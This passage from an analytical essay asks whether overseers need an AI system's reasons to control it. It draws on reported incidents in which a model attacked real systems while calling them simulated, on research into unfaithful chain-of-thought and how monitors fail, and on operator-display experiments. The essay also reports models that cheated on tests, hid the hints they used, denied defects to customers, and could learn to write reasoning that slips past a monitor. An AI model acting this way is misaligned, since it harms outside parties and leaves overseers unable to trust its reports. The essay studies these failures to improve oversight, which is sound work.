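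This works like the test for tracking, which checks what a system would do if the facts were different. Mythos 5's conduct does not seem to have depended on the reason it gave. At the end of July, Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value. Its first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model said.

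The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a sign that they were real. The model's stated reasons may therefore have differed from its internal process, but the tools can produce false translations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

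A monitor that reads a system's false reasoning can perform worse than one that reads no reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor, an AI model that reviews logs after the event for sabotage and reckless behaviour. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor treated the actions as having no real consequences. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In the incident involving the unreleased research model, access to the reasoning helped. The monitor caught the incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm it was doing and written about it.

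### An invented example: the reviewer

Knowing a system's true reasons can help a reviewer catch harmful actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer who sees only the actions catches 10 of the harmful ones. If she also sees the agent's true reasons, she catches 16.

Now suppose half the harmful actions come with false, reassuring reasons, and she catches only 20% of those actions. She still catches 80% of the harmful actions whose reasons are true. The table assumes that both groups are equally easy to catch from the actions alone.

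| Harmful actions | Number | Caught from actions alone | Caught with reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With true reasons | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| With false, reassuring reasons | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The false reasons cancel the whole benefit. More generally, if a share *f* of the harmful actions comes with false reasons, she catches 20 × (0.8 × (1 − *f*) + 0.2 × *f*), which simplifies to 16 − 12*f*. This is more than 10 only if *f* is below one half. The break-even share is lower if the false reasons are more persuasive. If they fooled her every time, she would be better off not reading any reasons once *f* passed 37.5%.

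The company can catch more harmful actions by adding a second reviewer who sees only the actions, and stopping any action that either reviewer objects to. The first reviewer catches 8 of the harmful actions with true reasons, and the second catches 5 of those with false reasons, so together they catch at least 13. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 15 on average. But this also causes more false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly stops 2% of the 980 harmless actions stops about 20 of them, which is as many as the total number of harmful actions.

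Results from Anthropic's monitor suggest that this arrangement is worth having, since one incident was visible mainly without the reasoning and another mainly with it. But they don't give a value for *f*, because a monitor's flags on a few long runs don't measure how often an agent gives false reasons in its ordinary work.

### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities of military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can make sense of why it does what it does.

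People can predict what a system will do without being able to explain it, and vice versa. A pilot might know from practice that the throttles stay back once the autothrottle is disconnected, but not know why they would otherwise move. The flight computer that surprised so many pilots follows fixed rules. An engineer with the manuals could explain any particular descent in an afternoon, but a pilot starting that descent may still be unable to predict what the aircraft will do next.

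This matters because the argument's first two premises are about prediction, while its third is about understanding. Understanding helps only if it lets people predict the system's behavior early enough to act.

A soldier can understand exactly how a landmine works and still have little control over whom it harms. When someone steps on the mine, the pressure works the trigger and the charge explodes, so there is no hidden reasoning to discover. But the soldier who buried it can't predict whether that person will be an enemy soldier next week or a farmer in ten years, and once he has left, he can't stop it from exploding.

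The landmine example is consistent with the argument, which claims only that access to reasoning is necessary for control, not sufficient. But it counts against the common hope that people will control a system once they can explain it. The soldier does not know who is coming and cannot stop the explosion. A fence and a sentry would partly solve both problems without improving his understanding of the mine.

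### Black boxes with a good record

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people can rely on a system they do not understand if it has done well in proper tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies moods. Knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete, so London thinks that explaining how a result comes about can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy.

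This is right about aspirin, and probably about many medical programs too. If a program reads the same kind of scan from the same kind of patient thousands of times, a hospital can learn most of what it needs to know from the program's error rate. Insisting on an explanation could do harm if it led the hospital to choose a less accurate program.

A trial supports a treatment for patients and uses like those in the trial. The argument about reasoning concerns new situations, so London's objection limits the argument's scope more than it refutes it. An agent that works for 30 hours on an open-ended task can also end up outside the conditions it was tested in much more easily than a pill can. For example, if it makes no progress on its assigned target, it may look for another one.

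The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood makes a related objection about the armed forces. He argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design systems or investigate unwanted behaviour. Soldiers, in his view, need to work with a system closely enough to predict its behaviour reliably, even without a full explanation of it.

This division of labour seems sensible for familiar missions. It works less well when the system does something new in the field, because the soldiers have to respond before any engineer can investigate. They need to know what the system is trying to do, but they don't need a full explanation.

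### Trusting people without reading their brains

Another objection is that we give surgeons, pilots and accountants a great deal of autonomy. We can supervise them without knowing their internal processes, so it seems unfair to demand more of machines.

This is a good objection to the claim that control requires knowing a system's internal process. But the argument here is about reasons, and people routinely ask each other for those. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute quotes a soldier who expected a punch in the face for recommending a plan to a commander just "because the computer said so". Commanders want to know the rationale before they accept a risk, and they would ask a human planner for it too.

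Supervisors also have a lot in common with the people they supervise. A head surgeon can guess how a tired colleague will go wrong because she has been tired herself, and a colleague who lies about a mistake may lose his job. Supervisors have much less shared experience to help them predict an AI agent's mistakes, and they can't use the threat of dismissal to get honest answers from it.

Asking the agent can also work badly. When Anthropic paused the replayed run and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time. It did so 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The researchers also asked why it was continuing when it had just admitted some chance of harm. In 56% of cases it answered that the environment was certainly simulated after all, and it stopped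 or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

Unlike an employee, a machine can be run again with one detail changed. Nobody can return an accountant to last Tuesday, change one document on his desk and see whether he still signs the form. Anthropic ran this kind of test on its models and learned what their conduct depended on without relying on the models' own explanations. Rerunning a system is an alternative to reading its reasons, but it takes time and a copy of the system, so it is better suited to testing and investigation than to a supervisor who has two seconds to decide.

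### Hard limits

The remaining objection is that people can restrict what a system can do, and then do not need to care why it does anything. If the database agent has no permission to delete records, its reasons for trying to delete them matter little in practice.

Armed forces already rely on limits of this kind. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three widely recognised forms of control. Two are limits set in advance, one on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack, and the other on where people may use it. The third is interaction with the weapon during use.

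*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why existing weapons that shoot down incoming projectiles are easier to judge than newer weapons. The user knows roughly where the force will land, is present to notice changes and switch the weapon off, and can understand the simple target profile, a projectile in the sky. Very little of this depends on following the machine's reasoning during the attack.

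The simulation incidents also support this objection. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A working barrier would have protected the outside companies regardless of how the models reasoned.

But the barrier had a gap, and the company didn't discover one of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August. Limits depend on someone setting them up correctly and foreseeing what they need to exclude. Puscas makes a similar point about weapons, arguing that the operator's ability to watch and intervene is there for when other forms of control fail or when circumstances change and the plan no longer fits. She also warns that displays meant to explain an AI system add complexity, which can weaken control. Experiments on such displays have had varied results.

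Automatic filters on actions are a more flexible kind of limit, but they have a similar weakness, because a filter that looks only at actions has trouble when the same action is harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Anthropic tested a filter that checks each action before it runs and blocks dangerous ones. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the unreleased research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked so much like a legitimate exercise.

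Limits also make a system less useful. The fire service could forbid its search robot to move rubble so that it never brings down a slab, but then the robot couldn't free anyone.

So the argument's conclusion is too broad. A person can control a system in many new situations without knowing its reasoning, if the limits on it hold or there is time to take over. Knowing the reasoning matters most for actions that people can't forbid without defeating the system's purpose, can't rehearse well enough beforehand, and can't undo. Moving a slab in a collapsed building is one such action. Before approving it, the operator needs to know what the robot has identified as supporting the slab, and she should check that against the video if she can.

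## Whether an AI model's written reasoning shows what drives it

The search robot's operator can check the robot's reasons against the video. An engineer overseeing the database agent has less evidence, because most of what she can learn about the agent's reasons comes from the chain of thought it wrote. How much she can trust that text depends partly on why the agent writes it.

### Why models write out their reasoning

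A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations called a forward pass. A single pass can do only a limited amount of calculation, so a model that has to answer at once tends to fail on problems with many steps. When the model writes the steps down, later passes can use the earlier results. The text then works as a kind of memory, like the carried digits in long multiplication, and the model could not solve a hard enough problem without it.

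People first got chatbots to write out a chain of thought by asking them to think step by step. Developers now train models to do this. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this training rewards good final answers, which favours reasoning that helps reach them, and it doesn't penalise anything in the reasoning itself. This should give a model little reason to leave out its real considerations.

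On an easy question, the model may have settled on its answer before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning then justifies that answer. Researchers can test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts mistakes, links the text's influence on the answer to the difficulty of the task.

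### Four properties that people run together

When somebody calls a model's reasoning transparent, they could mean several things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties:

- Reasoning is visible if an observer can read some version of it.
- It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.
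- A behaviour is localisable if researchers can find a small part of the model that causes it, and can change the behaviour predictably by changing that part.
- A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, human or machine, detects it more accurately than a simple baseline does, on cases the monitor has not seen before.

Suppose the database agent writes that it is merging two records because they share a phone number. The engineer can read this, so the reasoning is visible. It is faithful if the shared phone number is actually why the agent merges them. The error is monitorable if the engineer can tell from the text which merges will destroy a family's records, and localisable if a researcher can find what makes the agent rely so heavily on phone numbers and weaken it.

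Monitoring does not require complete faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. For this reason OpenAI, where they work, concentrates on monitorability. They also think complete faithfulness may be impossible to measure. Concentrating on monitorability seems right as a practical choice, although an overseer who wants to know why a system acted is still asking about faithfulness. The usual test of faithfulness is to introduce a cause for the model's behavior and check whether its written reasoning mentions it.

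### Planting a hint

A hint experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) used posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts where other readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. They asked a small model for its verdict on each post, first without and then with an added line that began, "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong". If the model sides with the author only after the line is added, and its reasoning discusses only the quarrel, the reasoning has left out something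 that affected the verdict.

The best-known results come from Anthropic in 2025. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are several generations old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a later DeepSeek model had the highest rate. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

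The kind of hint mattered too. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5% of cases. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Comparisons between studies are rough because the results depend on how the reasoning is classified. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

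These hints were all in the user's question, but an agent gets much of its information elsewhere, from files, emails and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with hints about what the user would like to hear. Identically worded hints appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. Some stated the user's preference outright, and others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the hint.

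All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

An overseer cares most about the share of answers that follow a hint with no sign of it in the reasoning. That share is the rate at which answers follow the hint, multiplied by the fraction of those answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose half of the answers follow the hint, which is close to the average in this study. If the reasoning records the decision to follow it in 80% of those cases, 10% of all answers follow the hint with no sign of it. If the reasoning records the decision in 20% of those cases, the figure is 40%. The database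 agent reads almost everything through tools, so the engineer should probably expect a figure closer to the worse case.

### When the model needs the text

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that results like these are weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so the reasoning it writes may be a justification after the fact. They argued that when a model can do a task only by writing out its reasoning, it has to put the important steps where a monitor can read them. In their experiments on such tasks, monitors did almost perfectly.

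Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on hard problems such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's file. They counted the written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then removed one fact from the file, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis.

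Suppose, hypothetically, that a model answers correctly 50% of the time when the file includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The patient's sex then contributed to at least (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%, of the correct answers in the first case, and monitorable reasoning should mention its influence in at least 20% of them. If the reasoning mentions it in 1%, the model scores 1/20 of what it should.

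In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could reach only by writing out its reasoning, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Since the model needed the text to reach these answers, the text was not a justification for a decision it had already made.

Bürger and colleagues explain the conflict with Emmons by distinguishing reasoning that a model needs to write out from reasoning that it doesn't. A model may need to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's sex into account in a single pass, without writing anything about it. They expect monitoring to work when what the monitor is looking for itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, an overseer reading the text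 has a fair chance of finding an elaborate plan, like the malicious upload in the simulation incidents, but is unlikely to find a bias. Their method also works only on averages, so it can show that a fact sways a fifth of the answers but not which ones.

Models can also produce misleading reasoning without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models sometimes answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

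### Whether a monitor can use what it reads

Even if the reasoning contains the information an overseer needs, someone has to notice it. In 2025 OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure how well one model, the monitor, can find this information in another model's reasoning. Some test whether the monitor can tell that a planted hint influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether it can identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

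The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one and be easier to monitor. This costs more to run, and OpenAI calls the extra cost a monitorability tax.

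Li and colleagues found a case where reading a model's reasoning didn't help in grading its work. They had an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in computer code, and used a jury of three OpenAI models to grade its analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It gave the right grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this uniform grading for two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B. Across the three models it graded, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses.

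In one of them, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters hidden in text would make a program set aside too little memory to copy it. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but it is wrong because the function that measures the text and the ones that copy it all stop at the same null character.

Two human experts who worked from the same information agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15 with either expert. So an overseer whose monitor misses something can't conclude that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the monitor may have been too weak. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

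A monitor's success can be just as hard to interpret. In their other study, Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and the model gave that answer on 112 of 398 questions. A monitor then sorted 22 cases by whether the model had been swayed, without error. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a rule that looked only at the model's final answer would have done equally well, so the monitor's success may not have depended on the reasoning.

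In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the correct answer helps models find errors in written reasoning. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from three leading models and established, partly with physicists' help, where each flawed solution first went wrong. Eight other models then looked for the errors, with and without the correct answer. Accuracy, averaged over flawed and sound solutions so that guessing scores 0.5, was 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it.

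When the monitors had the correct answer, they wrongly flagged fewer sound solutions and caught more flawed ones. But they caught more only among flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where their catch rate rose by 30 percentage points. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that contained an error but still reached the correct answer, and if anything caught fewer of them.

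The researchers then kept the flawed solutions unchanged but told the monitors that each solution's wrong answer was the certified correct one. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 points, to well below the share they had flagged when given no answer. In 55% of the cases where a monitor had earlier identified the exact wrong step, it now passed the solution. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a wrong answer certified as correct, flagging rose by 58 points, and most of the new flags identified a correct intermediate step as the error. Strong monitors were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions unaided and 19% when the false certificate agreed with them.

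Deferring to a certified answer is reasonable, because a reliable one is good evidence. Most of the 24 errors were minor, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. But an overseer reads reasoning mainly to catch bad processes behind acceptable results. If the agent's merged database has the expected number of records, a monitor given that number in advance may approve the reasoning without checking it closely. The remedy is easy to apply: have the monitor read the reasoning before it sees the result.

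### Whether this access will last

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued for protecting this kind of oversight in a 2025 position paper, calling it "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". It is an opportunity because models do some of their hardest thinking in language people can read, and it is fragile because nothing in ordinary training requires them to keep doing so. Korbak and colleagues propose monitoring this reasoning as one layer of oversight among several, and they want developers to keep it legible.

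OpenAI was fairly unconcerned about this in 2025, when two of its large training runs had not materially damaged monitorability, which is how well a model's behavior can be judged from its written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but it remained in some tests, including one on health questions where the patient had voiced an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion.

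Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested which mathematics competition problems Astra could solve without writing any. Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half only of those that take under 4 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems. Even so, the 31-minute figure is probably the most worrying number for Korbak's argument, because the case for reading a model's reasoning depends on the model needing to write it down. Models can also learn to write reasoning that gets past a monitor, especially if developers train them against one.

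New designs could make a model's written reasoning reveal even less about what drives it. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model with another unusual design, which drafts and refines many words at once, was about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart, although its reasoning was shorter.

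OpenAI has committed not to directly reward or punish its leading models for what they write in their reasoning. Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't break this commitment in any significant way.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose going further and training models to be easier to monitor. Their method rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model does next. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each followed by an answer, and the reward for each pair is

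reward = (1 / length of answer) × [log P(answer given its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer given each of the reasoning texts))]

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other texts. The average is 0.3, and the term in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four texts, the term would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help predict the answer. The method concentrates on the least informative texts. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given text, so that the model can't easily develop a private code.

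Anwar and colleagues tried this on models whose earlier training had spoiled their reasoning. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests without mentioning it. Before the extra training, it cheated 86% of the time and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, it cheated 27% of the time and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating, with few additional false alarms. Rewarding the model just for writing more raised the catch rate only to 4%. Another model had learned to deny product defects to customers. After the extra training, it denied defects in 25% of conversations about defective products, down from 56%, and the monitor's catch rate rose from 40% to 93%.

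This is encouraging, because the training method uses neither a monitor nor examples of bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. But the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating on the programming tests. Nobody yet knows whether the gains survive further training, and long tasks like the database agent's would be much more expensive to train on.

### What developers disclose

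All this assumes that the overseer can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the raw text. Some developers of commercial models have also shown the reasoning in full, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Others release a summary written afterward, or nothing.

Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They didn't test summaries, but Young's results suggest that the answers users see can omit much of what was in the reasoning. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed.

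Evaluators also cannot always see a model's reasoning or a summary of it. When the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated hacking tasks through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with an older model's.

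OpenAI runs monitors that read the full reasoning whenever Astra uses tools. When a company rents such a model for its database, the supplier can therefore see more of the agent's reasoning than the engineer responsible for the data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists monitoring of reasoning among 20 ways to govern AI models in use, and finds that most of the 20 remain effective only if the company running the model cooperates. The engineer can at least test how much she can see by running a hint experiment on her own agent, placing the hint in a customer record and checking whether it appears in whatever text the supplier gives her.

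### Reading the activations instead

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process each token, instead of its text. A simple tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect from the activations whether some property is present.

Probes, which use a model's internal activations, can predict its behavior better than monitors that read its written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict from part of a model's reasoning about a harmful request whether its response would be safe. On one set of requests, before any extra training, two monitors that read the text scored 60.5% and 63.8%, where guessing scores 50%. A probe scored 71.4%, and it also did better than the text monitors on the two other sets tested.

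A successful probe doesn't show what caused the behaviour. In their security study, Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise steps such as identifying a flaw or tracing the flow of data. The probes ranked a case with the step above a case without it 84% to 98% of the time, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. Because the model was rereading its own reasoning during the test, the probes may have detected little more than what the text already said.

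To test whether a pattern of activations affects a model's answer, researchers have to alter the pattern and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues took the pattern that the probe associated with identifying a flaw and held it at its average level while the model worked. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same with random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The result suggests that the pattern has some influence on the verdict, but the difference is close to what chance could produce.

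They were less successful with the expert hint. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned. Suppose the correct answer leads the hinted one by 4 points without the hint and trails it by 2 with the hint, a loss of 6 points. If copying the activations at one place in the model restores a lead of 1, it recovers 3 points, or half the loss. If copying at one place reliably recovered most of the loss, and had little effect in cases where the hint had changed nothing, that place would be a good candidate for the cause.

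Seven tests of this kind found no such place. The one promising signal disappeared when the researchers checked it on new cases. The hint's influence may be spread thinly through the model, or the tools may not be sensitive enough to find it. *Would this change your answer?* also reports a null result for interpretability tools, including on models that write out their reasoning.

The bigger limitation for an overseer is that somebody has to decide in advance what a probe should detect and collect labelled examples of it. This is feasible for harmful requests, because developers have seen thousands of them. It is much harder for errors that nobody has thought of, which are the ones where the engineer most needs the agent's reasons. She might learn from a probe that something about the next command resembles trouble, but not that the agent has mistaken a family for one customer, which she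 would need to know to correct the error.

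## What operators gain when a robot shows its reasons

A truthful account of a system's reasons must still be presented in a form a busy person can use. Psychologists have studied this step mostly with simulated robots and planning software. The researchers usually write the machine's reasons themselves, so there is no doubt about whether the stated reasons are the real ones, as there is with a chain of thought. The studies can then test whether operators make better decisions when they see those reasons.

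### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far a system shows its operator its state, reasons and expected results. Many of the experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, built on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In Endsley's theory, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and foresee what comes next. The Army model lists what a display should show about a robot to support each of these:

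- Level 1 is the robot's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the robot took into account.
- Level 3 is what the robot expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

At level 1, the search robot's screen might show a map, the battery charge, and a dashed line running up the east stairwell. Level 2 would add that the robot rejected the west stairwell because its scan showed a gap in the landing. Level 3 would add that the robot should arrive in four minutes, and that its scan of the east stairwell is 20 minutes old. An operator who felt an aftershock ten minutes ago could then see the problem with the plan, which is that it relies on a scan made before the aftershock. The level 1 screen would not have shown her this.

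Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted result. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it when *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the evidence for the Australian defence department.

How a display words its predictions also matters. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people take bigger risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, so they advise showing military operators the chance of success. I would be wary of extending that advice to the search robot, because its operator should think about failure before she lets it move a slab.

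A good display should help people trust the robot as much as its reliability warrants, which means trusting it less if it is unreliable. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, because a display that made people more likely to accept any advice would improve the first figure and worsen the second.

Another model, from Lyons and Havig's *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (2014), also covers how the person and the robot divide the work and what the robot can detect about the person's stress and workload. Lyons and Havig warn that irrelevant or excessive information can leave people less certain than before.

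### Choosing between two plans

The clearest gains come from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in which participants directed unmanned vehicles in simulated missions. For each mission, the planning software offered two plans and recommended Plan A. Plan A was the better choice in 63% of the 24 scenarios, according to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) in *Humans and Autonomy*. Participants had to work out when the other plan was better, using messages such as patrol reports and vehicle updates.

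Each participant saw eight scenarios with only the basic plan. In another eight, the display added the software's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how much of the area they would cover. In the remaining eight, it also showed the software's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right overall |
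|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The first two columns follow from the figures in Bhaskara, and the last combines them in a 63 to 37 ratio. Accepting Plan A every time would have been right in 63% of scenarios, and participants who saw only the plan did hardly better.

Seeing the reasons helped participants better judge when to agree, but did not make them agree much more often overall. They accepted Plan A in about 65% of scenarios with the plan only, 67% with reasons, and 63% with reasons and uncertainty.

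Showing uncertainty raised operators' rejection of bad plans by 14 percentage points but their acceptance of good plans by only 2. This may be because a note about fog helps operators see where a plan might fail, and so which incoming messages deserve attention.

In a follow-up study, Stowers and colleagues tested predictions and uncertainty separately. One display showed the plan and reasons, another added predicted results, and a third also added uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues report that uncertainty again improved decisions, most clearly the rejections. However, participants' trust did not rise significantly, and they rated the display with uncertainty lowest for usability. Stowers and colleagues did not publish enough detail to tell whether the difference in ratings was more than chance. Still, a designer who relied on asking operators which display they preferred might have picked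 the wrong one.

### An hour-old report of fog

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports convoy experiments in which more information did not help. Participants supervised a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone on a route through a simulated town. When trouble appeared on the map, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. RoboLeader was right 66% of the time. Participants could check its recommendations against messages from headquarters about whether the trouble was real or had cleared. They also had to watch the camera feeds for threats and answer questions from headquarters.

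The first group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change of path. The second also learned the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third learned the reason and the age of the report it was based on, such as one hour.

Sixty people completed the first experiment, in which the map showed events on the current route but nothing about the detour. The group given only reasons accepted fewer wrong recommendations than the group given no reasons. But the group given both reasons and the age of the report accepted more wrong recommendations than the group given only reasons, and not significantly fewer than the group given no reasons.

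Wright and colleagues call the added detail ambiguous, which seems a better explanation than Barnes and colleagues' view that it was superfluous. Anyone deciding whether to avoid fog would want to know that the report was an hour old, but participants had to work out what that implied while doing other work. On the search robot's screen, "scan taken before the last aftershock" would probably be more useful than "scan 20 minutes old", because the operator wouldn't have to work out why the age matters.

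In a second experiment, the map also showed events on the proposed detour. Showing reasons made little difference to how often participants accepted wrong advice, perhaps because they could compare the routes themselves. Showing the age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. Results also depended more on individual differences than in the first experiment. Showing reasons may therefore help operators most when they have little other information about the situation, but enough to check the reasons.

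### Accuracy, speed, workload and trust

Two other simulations had similarly mixed results. In one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitored a small robot travelling with an infantry squad. The experimenters paused the simulation to ask them about the robot's status, its reasoning and what would happen next. Showing predicted results improved participants' answers about the robot's reasoning and what would happen next, but when the display also showed uncertainty, participants no longer did significantly better than those with simpler displays.

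In the other study, people chose routes for a team of soldiers with a robot. Those who saw the robot's reasons used less fuel than those who saw only basic information, but adding predictions raised fuel use again.

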